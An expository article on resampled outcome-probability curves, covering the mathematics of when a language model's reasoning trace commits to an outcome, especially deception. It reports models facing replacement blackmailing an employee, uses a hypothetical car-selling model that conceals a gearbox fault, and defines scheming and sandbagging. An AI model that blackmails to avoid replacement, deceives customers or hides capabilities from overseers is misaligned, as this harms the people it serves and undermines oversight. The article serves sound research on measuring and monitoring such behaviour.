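# Sharp and gradual shifts in resampled outcome-probability curves, and what they show about when a language model decides

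## What is a resampled outcome-probability curve?

A resampled outcome-probability curve is a graph of how likely a language model is to reach a given result, such as a wrong answer to a maths problem or a lie to a customer, at successive points in the text it writes. To estimate the probability at one point, researchers cut the text there, let the model finish it many times, and count how many completions end in that result. They then repeat this at later points. Some curves stay flat for a while and then jump at a single sentence, while others rise a little with almost every sentence. The difference matters most when the result is a lie. If the probability of a lie jumps at one sentence, a monitor could in principle catch that sentence, but if the rise is spread over half the text, there may be no such sentence to catch.

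### How a model writes text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In their toy example, which has a vocabulary of four words, the text is "So long and thanks for" and the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To write, the model's software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities from the longer text, and draws again. Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning this way, called the reasoning trace, before they answer or act.

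The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of one-token probabilities, each depending only on what comes before it:

$$P(x_1 \dots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

A researcher can therefore cut off a trace the model wrote earlier and have the model continue it from that point. If the prompt and settings are unchanged, the new continuation is sampled from the same distribution as the original.

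The settings need some explaining, because they change the proportions in which the software draws. For each candidate token the model first computes a raw score, the logit. In the toy example the logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. A function named the softmax turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total. Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every logit before this happens:

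$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(u_w/T)}{\sum_v \exp(u_v/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ the four probabilities are unchanged. At $T = 0.7$ they become roughly 0.51, 0.33, 0.11 and 0.05, so the largest rises and the smallest ones fall. At $T = 2$ they flatten to about 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling under the name nucleus sampling. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get drawn often enough to derail the text. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With $p = 0.9$ in the toy example, "all", "the" and "your" add up to 0.92, so "that" drops out and the other three become 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.

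Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. *Large Language Models*, a chapter in an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, points out that the same context then always yields the same string. This makes greedy decoding useless for resampling, because a thousand continuations of one text would be identical and the share that ends in a lie could only be 0 or 1.

### From a cut trace to a curve

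The procedure starts from one finished trace, the base trace, split into sentences $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_m$. The first $k$ sentences form a prefix. The researcher holds the prefix fixed and samples $M$ continuations, each of which runs through the rest of the reasoning to a final answer or action. Each completed trace then gets an outcome label, such as deceptive or honest. The estimated probability of the outcome after sentence $k$ is the share of completed traces that carry the label:

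$$\hat p(k) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{prefix } k \text{ plus continuation } j \text{ ends in the outcome}\big]$$

If 17 of 50 continuations after the third sentence end in a lie, $\hat p(3)$ is 0.34. The hat marks an estimate of the true probability $p(k)$, which the share would approach if $M$ grew without limit. Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used this estimator to study deception in *The Point of No Return*. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had earlier resampled in much the same way at single tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*.

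*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) analyzes reasoning sentence by sentence, arguing that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps of reasoning. Cutting between sentences also requires fewer continuations than cutting between tokens. The mathematical reasoning traces in the paper's experiments averaged about 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At the paper's 100 continuations per cut, a full curve for an average trace takes about 14,400 continuations with cuts between sentences and about 420,000 with cuts between tokens.

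Reading a trace takes far less compute than resampling, but Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that it cannot show which sentences made a difference, because a single trace is one draw from a large distribution of traces the model might have written. In their tests, models facing replacement sometimes blackmailed an employee, and the models' reasoning contained sentences about self-preservation that look very much like a motive. Resampling without those sentences hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail.

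The height of the curve at sentence $k$, $\hat p(k)$, is the frequency of the outcome across reruns, for one base trace under one prompt and one set of decoding settings. It doesn't measure the content of sentence $k$ or the model's own prediction of what it will do. An innocent remark can raise the curve if lies tend to follow it, and a sinister one can leave it unchanged. A forced-answer curve, for which the experimenter stops the reasoning at each prefix and demands an immediate answer, looks similar but measures something else.

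Once the prefix contains the lie, every continuation counts as deceptive, so $p(k)$ is 1. If a researcher picks a base trace because it ended in deception, its curve must therefore end at 1, and only the earlier values are unknown.

### Steps, jumps and drifts

The route consists of steps. The step at sentence $k$ is the change that this sentence brings:

$$\Delta_k = p(k) - p(k-1)$$

A jump is one large step between neighbouring prefixes. A drift is a change made up of many small steps, mostly in the same direction. The definition of a jump doesn't set a threshold for "large". Merrill and Srivastava chose 0.3, and they use the term "commitment juncture" for a sentence boundary where the deception rate rises or falls by more than that.

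Suppose a model sells used cars by chat and has a note that one car's gearbox is faulty. A buyer asks whether the car has any problems. The model writes eight sentences of reasoning, the last of which contains the reply it will send. The outcome counts as deceptive if that reply conceals the fault. The two traces below illustrate the contrast, and both end in deception. Their numbers are invented and represent the exact probabilities $p(k)$, without sampling error.

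| Sentence $k$ | Trace A: $p(k)$ | Trace A: step | Trace B: $p(k)$ | Trace B: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | | 0.20 | |
| 2 | 0.22 | +0.02 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.42 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 0.20 | +0.02 | 0.53 | +0.11 |
| 5 | 0.85 | +0.65 | 0.66 | +0.13 |
| 6 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.78 | +0.12 |
| 7 | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| 8 | 1.00 | +0.05 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

In Trace A, four out of five continuations are still honest after the fourth sentence. The fifth sentence might be "Best to tell her the car has never had mechanical trouble", and after it most continuations conceal the fault. Trace B might instead contain a series of milder remarks, such as that the fault does not show on short drives, that the buyer seems keen, and that the car has stood on the lot for months. Each remark makes concealment somewhat more likely, but no single one accounts for the whole shift.

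Both curves climb from 0.20 to 1.00, so the steps in each column add up to 0.80. The traces differ only in how they divide up that total. Sentence 5 accounts for 0.65 of it in Trace A, while the largest step in Trace B is 0.13. By the 0.3 rule, Trace A has one commitment juncture and Trace B has none, although both end in the same lie. (And Trace B is the first to pass one half. It does so at sentence 4, where Trace A is still at 0.20, so the absence of a jump doesn't mean that the lie became likely any later.)

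### Deception and scheming

Deception here means a statement or move that leads someone to believe something false. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it more fully as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They deliberately leave aside whether an AI system literally has beliefs or goals. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, also leaves this aside and defines deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a false belief and leads to an action that benefits the system. Definitions of this kind suit resampling well, since nobody can look for intentions in thousands of continuations one at a time. However, the resulting labels describe only what the model did, not why it did it, a limitation that Merrill and Srivastava concede for their own labels.

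Park and colleagues discuss a case of deception by CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England that it would defend England there. Because the plan came before the promise, Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the episode. They could date the deceit from the order of the messages. A resampled curve is an attempt to date a deceit within a single stretch of reasoning, where there may be no earlier message that reveals the plan.

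Scheming is a narrower notion that means deceiving or hiding in pursuit of a goal that the system's overseers do not share. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines it similarly, as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. "Covert" means concealed from human oversight, and "misaligned" means different from what the developers or deployers intend or want. The paper's examples include strategic deception and sandbagging, which is hiding one's true capabilities for some purpose.

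Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word more strictly. His schemer is an AI that aims to perform well in training because this will help it, or other AIs, gain power later. An AI is not a schemer merely because it states a falsehood out of ignorance, lies about something other than itself, or pretends to be better aligned with human wishes than it is, but only to earn a high score on the current task.

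In the car example, the model can deceive the buyer without scheming against the dealer. If the dealer wants the car sold by any means and the model hides the gearbox fault, it is doing what the dealer wants. If the dealer has forbidden such concealment, and the model hides the fault anyway and keeps this from the dealer to serve a goal of its own, it is scheming in the broad sense, though still not in Carlsmith's. A label based only on whether the reply hides the fault is the same in both cases, so a curve for deception doesn't necessarily measure scheming.

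### What the two shapes might mean

The jump in Trace A may mean that the model decided at sentence 5, with the answer open until then and more or less settled afterwards. The jump could also be an artifact of measurement. With few continuations per prefix, chance alone can move two neighbouring estimates apart. A long sentence can also combine several small steps into one big one, and the threshold for calling a step a "juncture" is a matter of choice. A third possibility is that the jump is real but doesn't amount to a decision. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that if an outcome can depend on an unremarkable token, the model may have had no plan for its answer, and the outcome is settled as each token is drawn.

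The drift in Trace B also has two possible explanations. Each sentence may add a reason for concealment, so the probability rises as the reasons accumulate. Or the model may be gradually committing itself, with each sentence making it a little less likely to turn back, even if the later sentences add no new reasons.

Published studies have found both shapes, and not only for deception. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the confidence of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, in its final answer to maths problems. After most steps, the confidence was close either to its level without any reasoning or to its level at the end, which looks like Trace A. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured which action an agent would choose if forced to act immediately. The average probability of the action it eventually took rose from 0.35 over the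 first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 over the last quarter, which the paper describes as a gradual change. Macar and colleagues gave a model a hint towards a wrong answer, then resampled from its reasoning with the hint removed. The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually over the whole trace.

The first four sentences of Trace A did not make the lie inevitable, since only 20% of the continuations from sentence 4 ended in it ($p(4) = 0.20$). If the lie had already been inevitable and the fifth sentence had only put it into words, $p(4)$ would have been close to 1.

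## What does probability theory require of such a curve?

Probability theory allows jumps like the one in Trace A but limits how common they can be. It also shows that some steady rises come from how researchers pick their traces. The results below concern the true probabilities $p(k)$, without sampling error.

### The average next step is zero

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, write a probability like $p(k)$ as a sum over every possible continuation of the prefix, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it. Grouping the continuations by their first sentence $s$ gives

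$$p(k) = \sum_{s} q(s)\, p(k, s)$$

Here $q(s)$ is the chance that the model writes $s$ next, and $p(k,s)$ is the probability of the outcome once $s$ has joined the prefix. So the present height of the curve is the average of its possible next heights. If the base trace comes from the same sampler as the continuations (same model, same prompt, same decoding settings), its next sentence is a random draw from $q$, and therefore

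$$E\big[\,p(k+1) \mid \text{first } k \text{ sentences}\,\big] = p(k)$$

A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026), which uses martingales to choose between reasoning steps, compares this to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings. *Just on Time* (2026) uses the fact that the probability of a fixed event given a growing context is always a martingale, and applies it to models that fill in text in any order.

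A single curve can still climb for a long time, as Trace B does. But nobody could have predicted from the prefix, on average, that it would climb rather than fall. (In probability theory "drift" often means a predictable trend, which isn't the sense used here.)

Other measures of what a model "believes" don't have this guarantee. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a second model rate the confidence that reasoning texts expressed, from 0 to 1, before and after the reasoning. They found that the starting confidence predicted the change across many models, prompts and subjects, which it wouldn't for a martingale. Confidence tended to move further in the direction it already leaned. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) had earlier applied the martingale property to the predictions models make from examples in their prompts, and *From Drift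 to Coherence* (2026) applies it to a series of answers that a model generates itself. In these studies a violation is a finding about the model, whereas a violation in a resampled curve means that the base trace and the continuations came from different samplers, or that somebody selected the traces.

### Predictable sentences cannot move the curve

Suppose the model has probability $q$ of writing a next sentence that takes the curve to $p'$, and that the alternatives take it to $r$ on average. Then $p(k) = q\,p' + (1-q)\,r$, and a little rearranging gives

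$$p' - p(k) = (1-q)(p' - r)$$

Since $p'$ and $r$ both lie between 0 and 1, the step can't be larger than $1-q$. A sentence that the model had a 95% chance of writing moves the curve by at most 0.05, and one it was certain to write doesn't move it at all. A commitment juncture is a step of more than 0.3, so the model must have had less than a 70% chance of writing that sentence. Upward jumps have a second limit, because $q\,p'$ can't exceed $p(k)$. The fifth sentence of Trace A raised the curve from 0.20 to 0.85, so the model's chance of writing it was at most 0.20/0.85, or about 24%.

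In this argument, $q$ has to be the total probability of all sentences with the same effect. The exact wording of almost any sentence is improbable, but if the model was bound to write some paraphrase of it, and all the paraphrases lead to the same outcome probability, the curve stays flat.

So a flat stretch can contain important text. The car seller might always begin by noting that the gearbox is faulty and that the buyer doesn't know. The seller couldn't lie about the gearbox without knowing this, but the sentence doesn't move the curve, because every continuation sampled from the start already included it. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about competition mathematics. A long multiplication that the model performs reliably doesn't change the probability of a correct answer, even though the model can't skip it.

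### A fixed budget for movement

The martingale property also fixes the total amount of movement, if one measures movement by squaring the steps. Let $p_0$ be the probability of the outcome before the first sentence, and $m$ the number of sentences. The total change $p(m) - p_0$ is the sum of all the steps. Squaring that sum produces the square of each step plus products of different steps, and the products average to zero because the later step in each pair averages to zero whatever came before it. That leaves

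$$E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Delta_k^2\Big] = E\big[(p(m) - p_0)^2\big]$$

At the end of the trace the outcome has either happened or not. So $p(m)$ is 1 with probability $p_0$ and 0 otherwise, and the right-hand side is

$$p_0(1-p_0)^2 + (1-p_0)\,p_0^2 = p_0(1-p_0)$$

With $p_0 = 0.3$, the expected sum of squared steps is 0.21, whether the curve is sharp or gradual. If one sentence decides the outcome, the curve jumps from 0.3 to 1 in 30% of traces, a squared step of 0.49, and drops from 0.3 to 0 in the other 70%, a squared step of 0.09. The average is $0.3 \times 0.49 + 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.21$, so that sentence accounts for the whole sum. If fifty steps of equal size make up the sum instead, each measures $\sqrt{0.21/50}$, or about 0.065.

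Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, prove a more general version for the beliefs of a rational observer. They define the uncertainty of a belief $p$ as $p(1-p)$ and show that between any two moments, the expected sum of squared changes in belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In their simplest example, an observer watches two coin tosses and tracks the chance of two heads, which starts at 1/4. If the tosses are heads then tails, the belief moves from 1/4 to 1/2 to 0, and the squared changes sum to 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to 0 and the sum is 1/16. The average over all four sequences is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4.

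The budget limits the average number of jumps. Each commitment juncture uses more than 0.3² = 0.09, so at $p_0 = 0.3$ a trace contains fewer than 0.21/0.09, or about 2.3, on average. If the model lies in only 5% of traces, the budget shrinks to 0.0475 and the average is below about 0.53. These averages cover all the traces the model might write from the prompt, including honest ones, and a single trace can use more or less than the budget.

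The split of squared movement between deceptive and honest traces isn't fixed either, which matters for interpreting a drift. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who wins an election if he gets through every remaining day without a gaffe. If the campaign lasts a hundred days and his overall chance of victory is one half, then in a winning campaign the probability of victory rises from 0.5 to 1 in steps of about 0.005, with almost no squared movement. In a losing campaign, it rises slowly for a while and then falls to zero in one day. Losing campaigns therefore account for nearly all the squared movement.

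A model could produce lies in the same way. Suppose that at each sentence it has a small chance of abandoning the lie and telling the truth. The probability of deception would then rise smoothly in deceptive traces and fall suddenly in honest ones, although one process produces both. Merrill and Srivastava found a similar pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, where only 16.0% of deceptive traces contained an upward commitment juncture, while 71.0% of honest traces contained a downward one. But this could also be just because deception started out likely in their scenarios, so its probability had further to fall in honest traces.

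To measure how concentrated the movement is in a given curve, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use a ratio which, for a yes/no outcome and $K$ steps, comes to

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_k |\Delta_k|\big)^2}{K \sum_k \Delta_k^2}$$

The ratio equals 1 if all the steps have the same size and $1/K$ if all the change happens in one step. For the seven steps in the earlier table, it is 0.26 for Trace A and 0.99 for Trace B. Across sixteen open-weight models and four reasoning benchmarks, the ratio varied somewhat more between traces of the same model on the same task (a standard deviation of 0.25) than from model to model (0.21). Calling a model "sharp" or "gradual" based on a few traces would therefore be risky.

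### Traces chosen because they ended in a lie

Everything so far assumes that the base trace is a random draw. Researchers who study deception usually pick traces that ended in deception, and for those the average step is no longer zero.

For example, a curve might be at 0.30 when the model writes one of two sentences with equal probability. The first raises the curve to 0.50 and the second lowers it to 0.10, so the average is still 0.30. If we keep only the traces that end in a lie, we keep half of those with the first sentence but only a tenth of those with the second, so five in six of the remaining traces have the first sentence. The curve's average value after the sentence is then $\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.50 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.10 = 0.43$, a rise of 0.13 that comes entirely from selecting traces by their outcome.

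In general, Bayes' rule multiplies the chance of each next sentence by $p(k,s)/p(k)$ among traces that end in deception. The expected next height is then

$$\sum_s q(s)\,\frac{p(k,s)}{p(k)}\,p(k,s) = \frac{E[p(k+1)^2]}{p(k)} = p(k) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p(k+1))}{p(k)}$$

where the expectation and the variance are over the sentences that the model might write next, without the filter. So the expected step is the variance divided by $p(k)$, which is never negative. (In the example, 0.04/0.30 = 0.13.) Among honest traces the expected step is minus the variance divided by $1 - p(k)$, which is never positive.

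The average curve in deceptive traces can therefore rise without any growing intention to deceive. If we define the outcome as "the final reply has an even number of letters" and keep only the traces that end that way, their average curve will rise from about one half to 1. That rise would not show that the model had become steadily more determined to write an even number of letters.

Bachmann and colleagues prove a version of this for correct answers. Among traces that reach the right answer, the average probability of getting there never falls from one token to the next. They take this to reflect the intuition that reasoning accumulates evidence. Reasoning may do so, but the theorem isn't evidence that it does, because it holds equally for an outcome like having an even number of letters. They also found that, by their measure, only 15% to 45% of successful traces, depending on the model,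 had curves that rose without falling back. They describe the other, erratic curves as going against the theorem, but the theorem only concerns the average, so any single curve can fall without contradicting it.

Balanced datasets don't remove the problem. Merrill and Srivastava keep one honest and one deceptive trace from each starting state. If the model lies 20% of the time from some state, both true curves start at 0.20, but one has to end at 1 and the other at 0. Their average climbs from 0.20 to 0.50, even though the underlying process has no upward trend. Recovering the flat average requires weighting the deceptive trace by 0.2 and the honest one by 0.8.

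Selecting deceptive traces also makes jumps more common. Among traces that share the first four sentences of Trace A, its fifth sentence appears 0.85/0.20, or 4.25, times as often in the deceptive ones as in all of them. The jump is real, but its frequency among deceptive traces overstates how often the model makes it.

The same effect probably contributed to the gradual rise from 0.35 to 0.92 in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, because that average follows whichever action the agent eventually took. It isn't clear how much, since the martingale argument doesn't strictly apply to forced-answer curves like these.

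### Greedy base traces with sampled continuations

The martingale property also fails if the base trace and the continuations come from different samplers. Let $b(s)$ be the probability of the next sentence under the settings for the base trace, and $q(s)$ its probability under the settings for the continuations. The expected step is then

$$E[\Delta_{k+1}] = \sum_s \big(b(s) - q(s)\big)\,p(k,s)$$

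This is zero if $b$ and $q$ are equal, and otherwise it generally isn't.

The extreme case is a greedy base trace, in which the model always takes the most likely token. For simplicity, suppose each sentence is a single choice. At each of ten points, the model has a 60% chance of writing a mild excuse for concealment, which raises the probability of a lie by 0.04, and a 40% chance of writing something more scrupulous, which lowers it by 0.06. These changes cancel out on average, since $0.6 \times 0.04 = 0.4 \times 0.06$, so a sampled base trace has no expected trend. With greedy decoding, the model takes the 60% option every time, so a curve that starts at 0.30 rises to 0.70 in ten equal steps on every run.

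The Doob decomposition, a theorem in probability, makes the difference precise. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* explains that the theorem splits any such sequence in exactly one way into a predictable trend and a martingale of unpredictable fluctuations. With matched sampling, the trend is zero. A greedy trace is deterministic, so its whole curve is trend, including any jumps.

This affects some of the best-known curves. Bigelow and colleagues decoded their base paths greedily in at least some cases and sampled the continuations. They also weighted each sampled continuation by its own probability, which gives likely continuations more influence than their share of the draws. In one trivia example, the correct answer "Robin Tunney" remains the most likely until the 34th token of a greedy path, when the distribution collapses to "Mia Sara". The collapse shows how much the answer depends on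 what the model writes there, but not how often sampled traces collapse like that. A slow trend along a greedy path could also come from the decoding rule alone.

Using the same sampler for the base trace and the continuations is fairly easy. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), which tracks uncertainty about the final answer, samples 16 continuations per prefix with the same decoding settings as the base trace.

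### When the theory predicts a narrow transition

The budget fixes how much a curve moves but not where. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) partly answers this by studying "critical windows", short stretches of generation in which a feature of the final output appears. It treats a model's possible outputs as a mixture of groups, such as safe and harmful replies, and studies them with the same experiment that produces a resampled curve.

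Their main theorem concerns a smaller group inside a larger one, such as correct solutions among all solutions to a maths problem. If a prefix shows that the text belongs to the larger group but not yet whether it belongs to the smaller one, new continuations look like samples from the larger group. Once the prefix also shows that the text belongs to the smaller group, they look like samples from that group. The critical window is the stretch between these two stages, and it is narrow if texts from the two groups look alike up to some point and then quickly become distinguishable. The theorem needs no assumption about the form of the distributions, but it is uninformative when the groups separate so gradually that no suitable cut exists.

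Bayes' rule translates this into the shape of the curve. When the model writes sentence $s$, the odds of deception change by a factor:

$$\frac{p(k+1)}{1-p(k+1)} = \frac{p(k)}{1-p(k)} \times \frac{P(s \mid \text{ends in deception})}{P(s \mid \text{ends honestly})}$$

Both probabilities in the last fraction are for the same prefix. In Trace A, the fifth sentence raises the odds of a lie from 0.25 to 5.67, so that sentence must be about 23 times as common in continuations that end in a lie as in honest ones. In Trace B, each sentence before the last is about 1.6 to 2.5 times as common. A jump requires a sentence that honest continuations hardly ever contain. If lies and honest answers follow from similar reasoning that differs slightly in emphasis, the curve changes gradually.

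Li and colleagues work out both kinds of case. In their model of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce harmful content), safe replies open with some form of refusal and harmful ones don't, so the two groups separate within the first few tokens and the window is only a few tokens wide. They also model solving a maths problem as a random walk in which a strong solver steps towards the answer with probability $0.5 + \delta$ and a weak one with probability $0.5 - \delta$. The width of the window is then proportional to $1/\delta^2$ and doesn't depend on the length of the text. If $\delta$ falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the window becomes 25 times wider. Such a window may cover hundreds of steps and still be narrow compared with a very long trace.

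One test of the theory had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fill in five blanks with one of two words each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". The probability of getting the same answers again jumped exactly at the tokens that revealed each answer, as the theory predicted. This was an easy test, because the separating tokens were known in advance. In free-form reasoning, nobody knows beforehand which sentences separate the groups, so the theory explains why narrow transitions arise but can't yet predict where they will occur.

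To study reasoning, Li and colleagues cut solutions at successive fractions of their length, resampled 100 times at each cut, and counted a critical window wherever the probability of repeating the original answer jumped by more than 0.5. On the MATH benchmark, such windows appeared in 42.2% of solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 30.2% from Phi-3-7B-Instruct and 16.6% from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Solutions with a window were also less accurate on every benchmark, which Li and colleagues connect with mistakes in the reasoning. Part of that link may be arithmetic, because the curve shows the probability of the answer the solution ended with. It therefore has to finish near 1, and it can't jump by more than 0.5 if it starts the jump above 0.5. If a model usually gets a question right, the curves for its correct solutions start high and have little room for a window, while those for its wrong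 solutions start low and have further to rise.

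## How good is the evidence that the measured jumps are real?

The results above are stated as if $p(k)$ were known. Researchers only have the estimate $\hat p(k)$, usually from a few dozen continuations, and chance alone can make a flat curve appear to have a step or hide a slow rise. Most of the evidence for jumps comes from Bigelow and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to whole curves, and from Merrill and Srivastava, who counted every step above a fixed size. The jumps in the clearest examples are much too large to be noise, but it is harder to say how many of the others are real.

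### Change points in GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024 on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations out of date. It had no separate reasoning stage, so they got it to reason by starting its answer with "Let's think step by step". They limited their analysis to about 30 questions from each of seven tasks because a single base trace required about a million tokens and cost about two dollars.

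At each token of the base trace, they took every alternative that had at least a 5% chance of coming next (up to ten of them) and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, then extracted the final answers. This gave them the share of every possible answer at every token, which they reduced to one number per token, the distance between the current shares $o_t$ and the shares at the start:

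$$y_t = \lVert o_t - o_0 \rVert$$

A change-point model then cuts this series into segments and fits a separate straight line to each. A change point is a place where one line ends and another begins, with a new level or a new slope. The model is Bayesian, so it gives a probability for each possible number of change points. The paper counts a trace as having at least one if

$$\frac{P(\text{at least one change point} \mid y)}{P(\text{no change point} \mid y)} > 9$$

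which means a probability above 90%. The paper calls this ratio a Bayes factor. Strictly speaking, a Bayes factor measures how much the data shift the odds, and the two are equal only if the odds were even beforehand. This can matter a lot. A model that gives equal prior weight to every number of change points from zero to ten starts at odds of 10 to 1 in favour of at least one, before it has seen any data.

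| Task | What the model has to do | Traces with at least one change point |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% |
| StoryCloze | write a five-sentence story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| GSM8k | solve maths word problems | 27% |
| AQuA | solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% |
| HotpotQA | answer trivia questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| MMLU | answer exam questions from many subjects | 43% |
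| LastLetter | join the last letters of four names | 63% |

With about 30 questions per task, these percentages are rough. LastLetter's measured rate is 63%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. The gap between GSM8k and MMLU could easily be due to chance.

At one extreme, CoinFlip is so simple for GPT-3.5 that the answer is practically fixed from the first token. At the other, the answer in LastLetter often stays uncertain until the model writes it down, and the curve then collapses to a single outcome. Similarly, the curve for a physics question from MMLU is stable for most of the trace and collapses when the model starts to write the value of an acceleration, where the digit 9 had a 54% chance and the digit 8 had 29%. These jumps are real, but they happen where the model states its answer. The equivalent in a deception experiment would be a jump at the sentence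 that contains the lie.

The jump in the "Mia Sara" trivia question is more interesting because it comes long before the final answer. The model first had to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. It wrote "Mia", although Mia Sara was born on June 19, 1967. If it writes "Robin" there instead, the distribution of final answers is completely different. The leading answer had a share of roughly 40% at the start of the trace, and by the end Mia Sara's share was almost 100%.

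This collapse can't be a fluke of sampling. The continuations are sampled anew at each token, so a chance fluctuation at one token would disappear at the next. Instead, all the measurements after the jump show the same new level. The main advantage of fitting a model to the whole curve is that it uses all these measurements together.

The evidence for the less dramatic change points is weaker. Bigelow and colleagues report a high false positive rate for curves that hardly move, because the software rescales each curve before fitting it, which magnifies tiny fluctuations. They dealt with this by tuning a noise setting by hand and adding random noise to the curves. They also chose the distance measure whose results agreed best with their own judgment of where the changes were. These fixes are reasonable, but they mean the detector partly reproduces what its users already saw in the graphs.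 The 0% for CoinFlip is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the tuning was meant to suppress false alarms on flat curves like those.

Each estimate is also less precise than an unweighted estimate from 30 continuations would be, because it weights every continuation by its probability. If one of the 30 is ten times as likely as each of the others, the result is about as noisy as an unweighted estimate from 12 continuations.

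A token that the model was almost certain to write can't move the true curve much, so change points should rarely fall on such tokens. Yet Bigelow and colleagues found almost no relation between change points and token probability, and many of the most confident change points were at tokens with a high probability. They take this as evidence that forks aren't simply unlikely tokens that send the model toward a different outcome. They may be right if "high" means around 60%. For tokens close to 100%, it's more likely that the detector placed the change a token or two away from its true position, or that the change is spurious.

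The method can also miss jumps. Because $y_t$ measures only the distance from the starting point, it doesn't change when the model switches suddenly between two answers that are equally far from the start. For example, if there are two possible answers and the probability of one starts at 0.5, a later jump from 0.2 to 0.8 has no effect on $y_t$.

### Breaks in a random walk

A more basic problem is that, when there is no change point, the change-point model assumes one straight line plus independent noise. A curve without any special token could instead be a random walk, in which every token shifts the probability slightly up or down and the shifts persist. A random walk is the simplest kind of martingale, so probability theory allows a resampled curve to behave this way as long as it stays between 0 and 1.

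Econometricians encountered this problem in the 1990s. A standard method for estimating when a series breaks works well for many kinds of data, but Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995) found in *Spurious Break* that it can indicate a break near the middle of a series that has none. This can happen when the series is "integrated of order one", a class that includes random walks. Bai (1998) proved this mathematically in *A Note on Spurious Break*.

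A short calculation shows where the effect comes from. If we fit a constant level to a long random walk of length $L$, the expected sum of squared errors is proportional to $L^2$, because a longer walk wanders further. Suppose we cut the walk at a fraction $\lambda$ of its length and fit a separate level to each part. The expected error becomes

$$\frac{\text{error with a break}}{\text{error without a break}} = \lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$$

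This ratio is smallest at $\lambda = 1/2$, where it equals one half. So a break in the middle halves the error on average, even though nothing happened there. If the data were 100 independent measurements around a constant level, a break at a place chosen in advance would reduce the error by only about 1%. The halved error therefore counts as overwhelming evidence for a break in a test designed for independent noise. Fitting sloped lines doesn't solve the problem, because the error for a line is also proportional to $L^2$, so the ratio stays the same.

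The number of breaks is also unreliable. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, showed that the Schwarz criterion, a common rule for deciding how many breaks to include, finds far too many in such series. They suggest that this criterion may approximate what a person would infer from looking at the graph, so checking the results by eye isn't much protection. *Wrong estimation of the true number of shifts in structural break models* shows by proof and simulation that some selection rules make a related error, splitting a steady trend into a series of steps. The sloped segments in Bigelow and colleagues' model don't prevent the first error, but they should mostly prevent the second, and their paper does describe many StoryCloze curves as gradual drifts.

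We don't know how many of the reported change points are spurious in this sense. In HotpotQA, GSM8k and AQuA, most of them fall in the middle of the response, where false breaks in a random walk also tend to fall. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these change points may correspond to individual reasoning steps, which also tend to be in the middle, so their location doesn't show whether they are real. But a random walk with small steps can't explain the Mia Sara collapse, because almost all of the movement happens at one token.

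Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, offer a better alternative to the straight line. One of their examples comes from a probe lowered into a borehole, whose readings should change abruptly when it passes from one layer of rock to another. A standard method finds far too many changes, because the readings also fluctuate within each layer. Their model allows for both:

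$$y_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \mu_k = \mu_{k-1} + \eta_k + \delta_k$$

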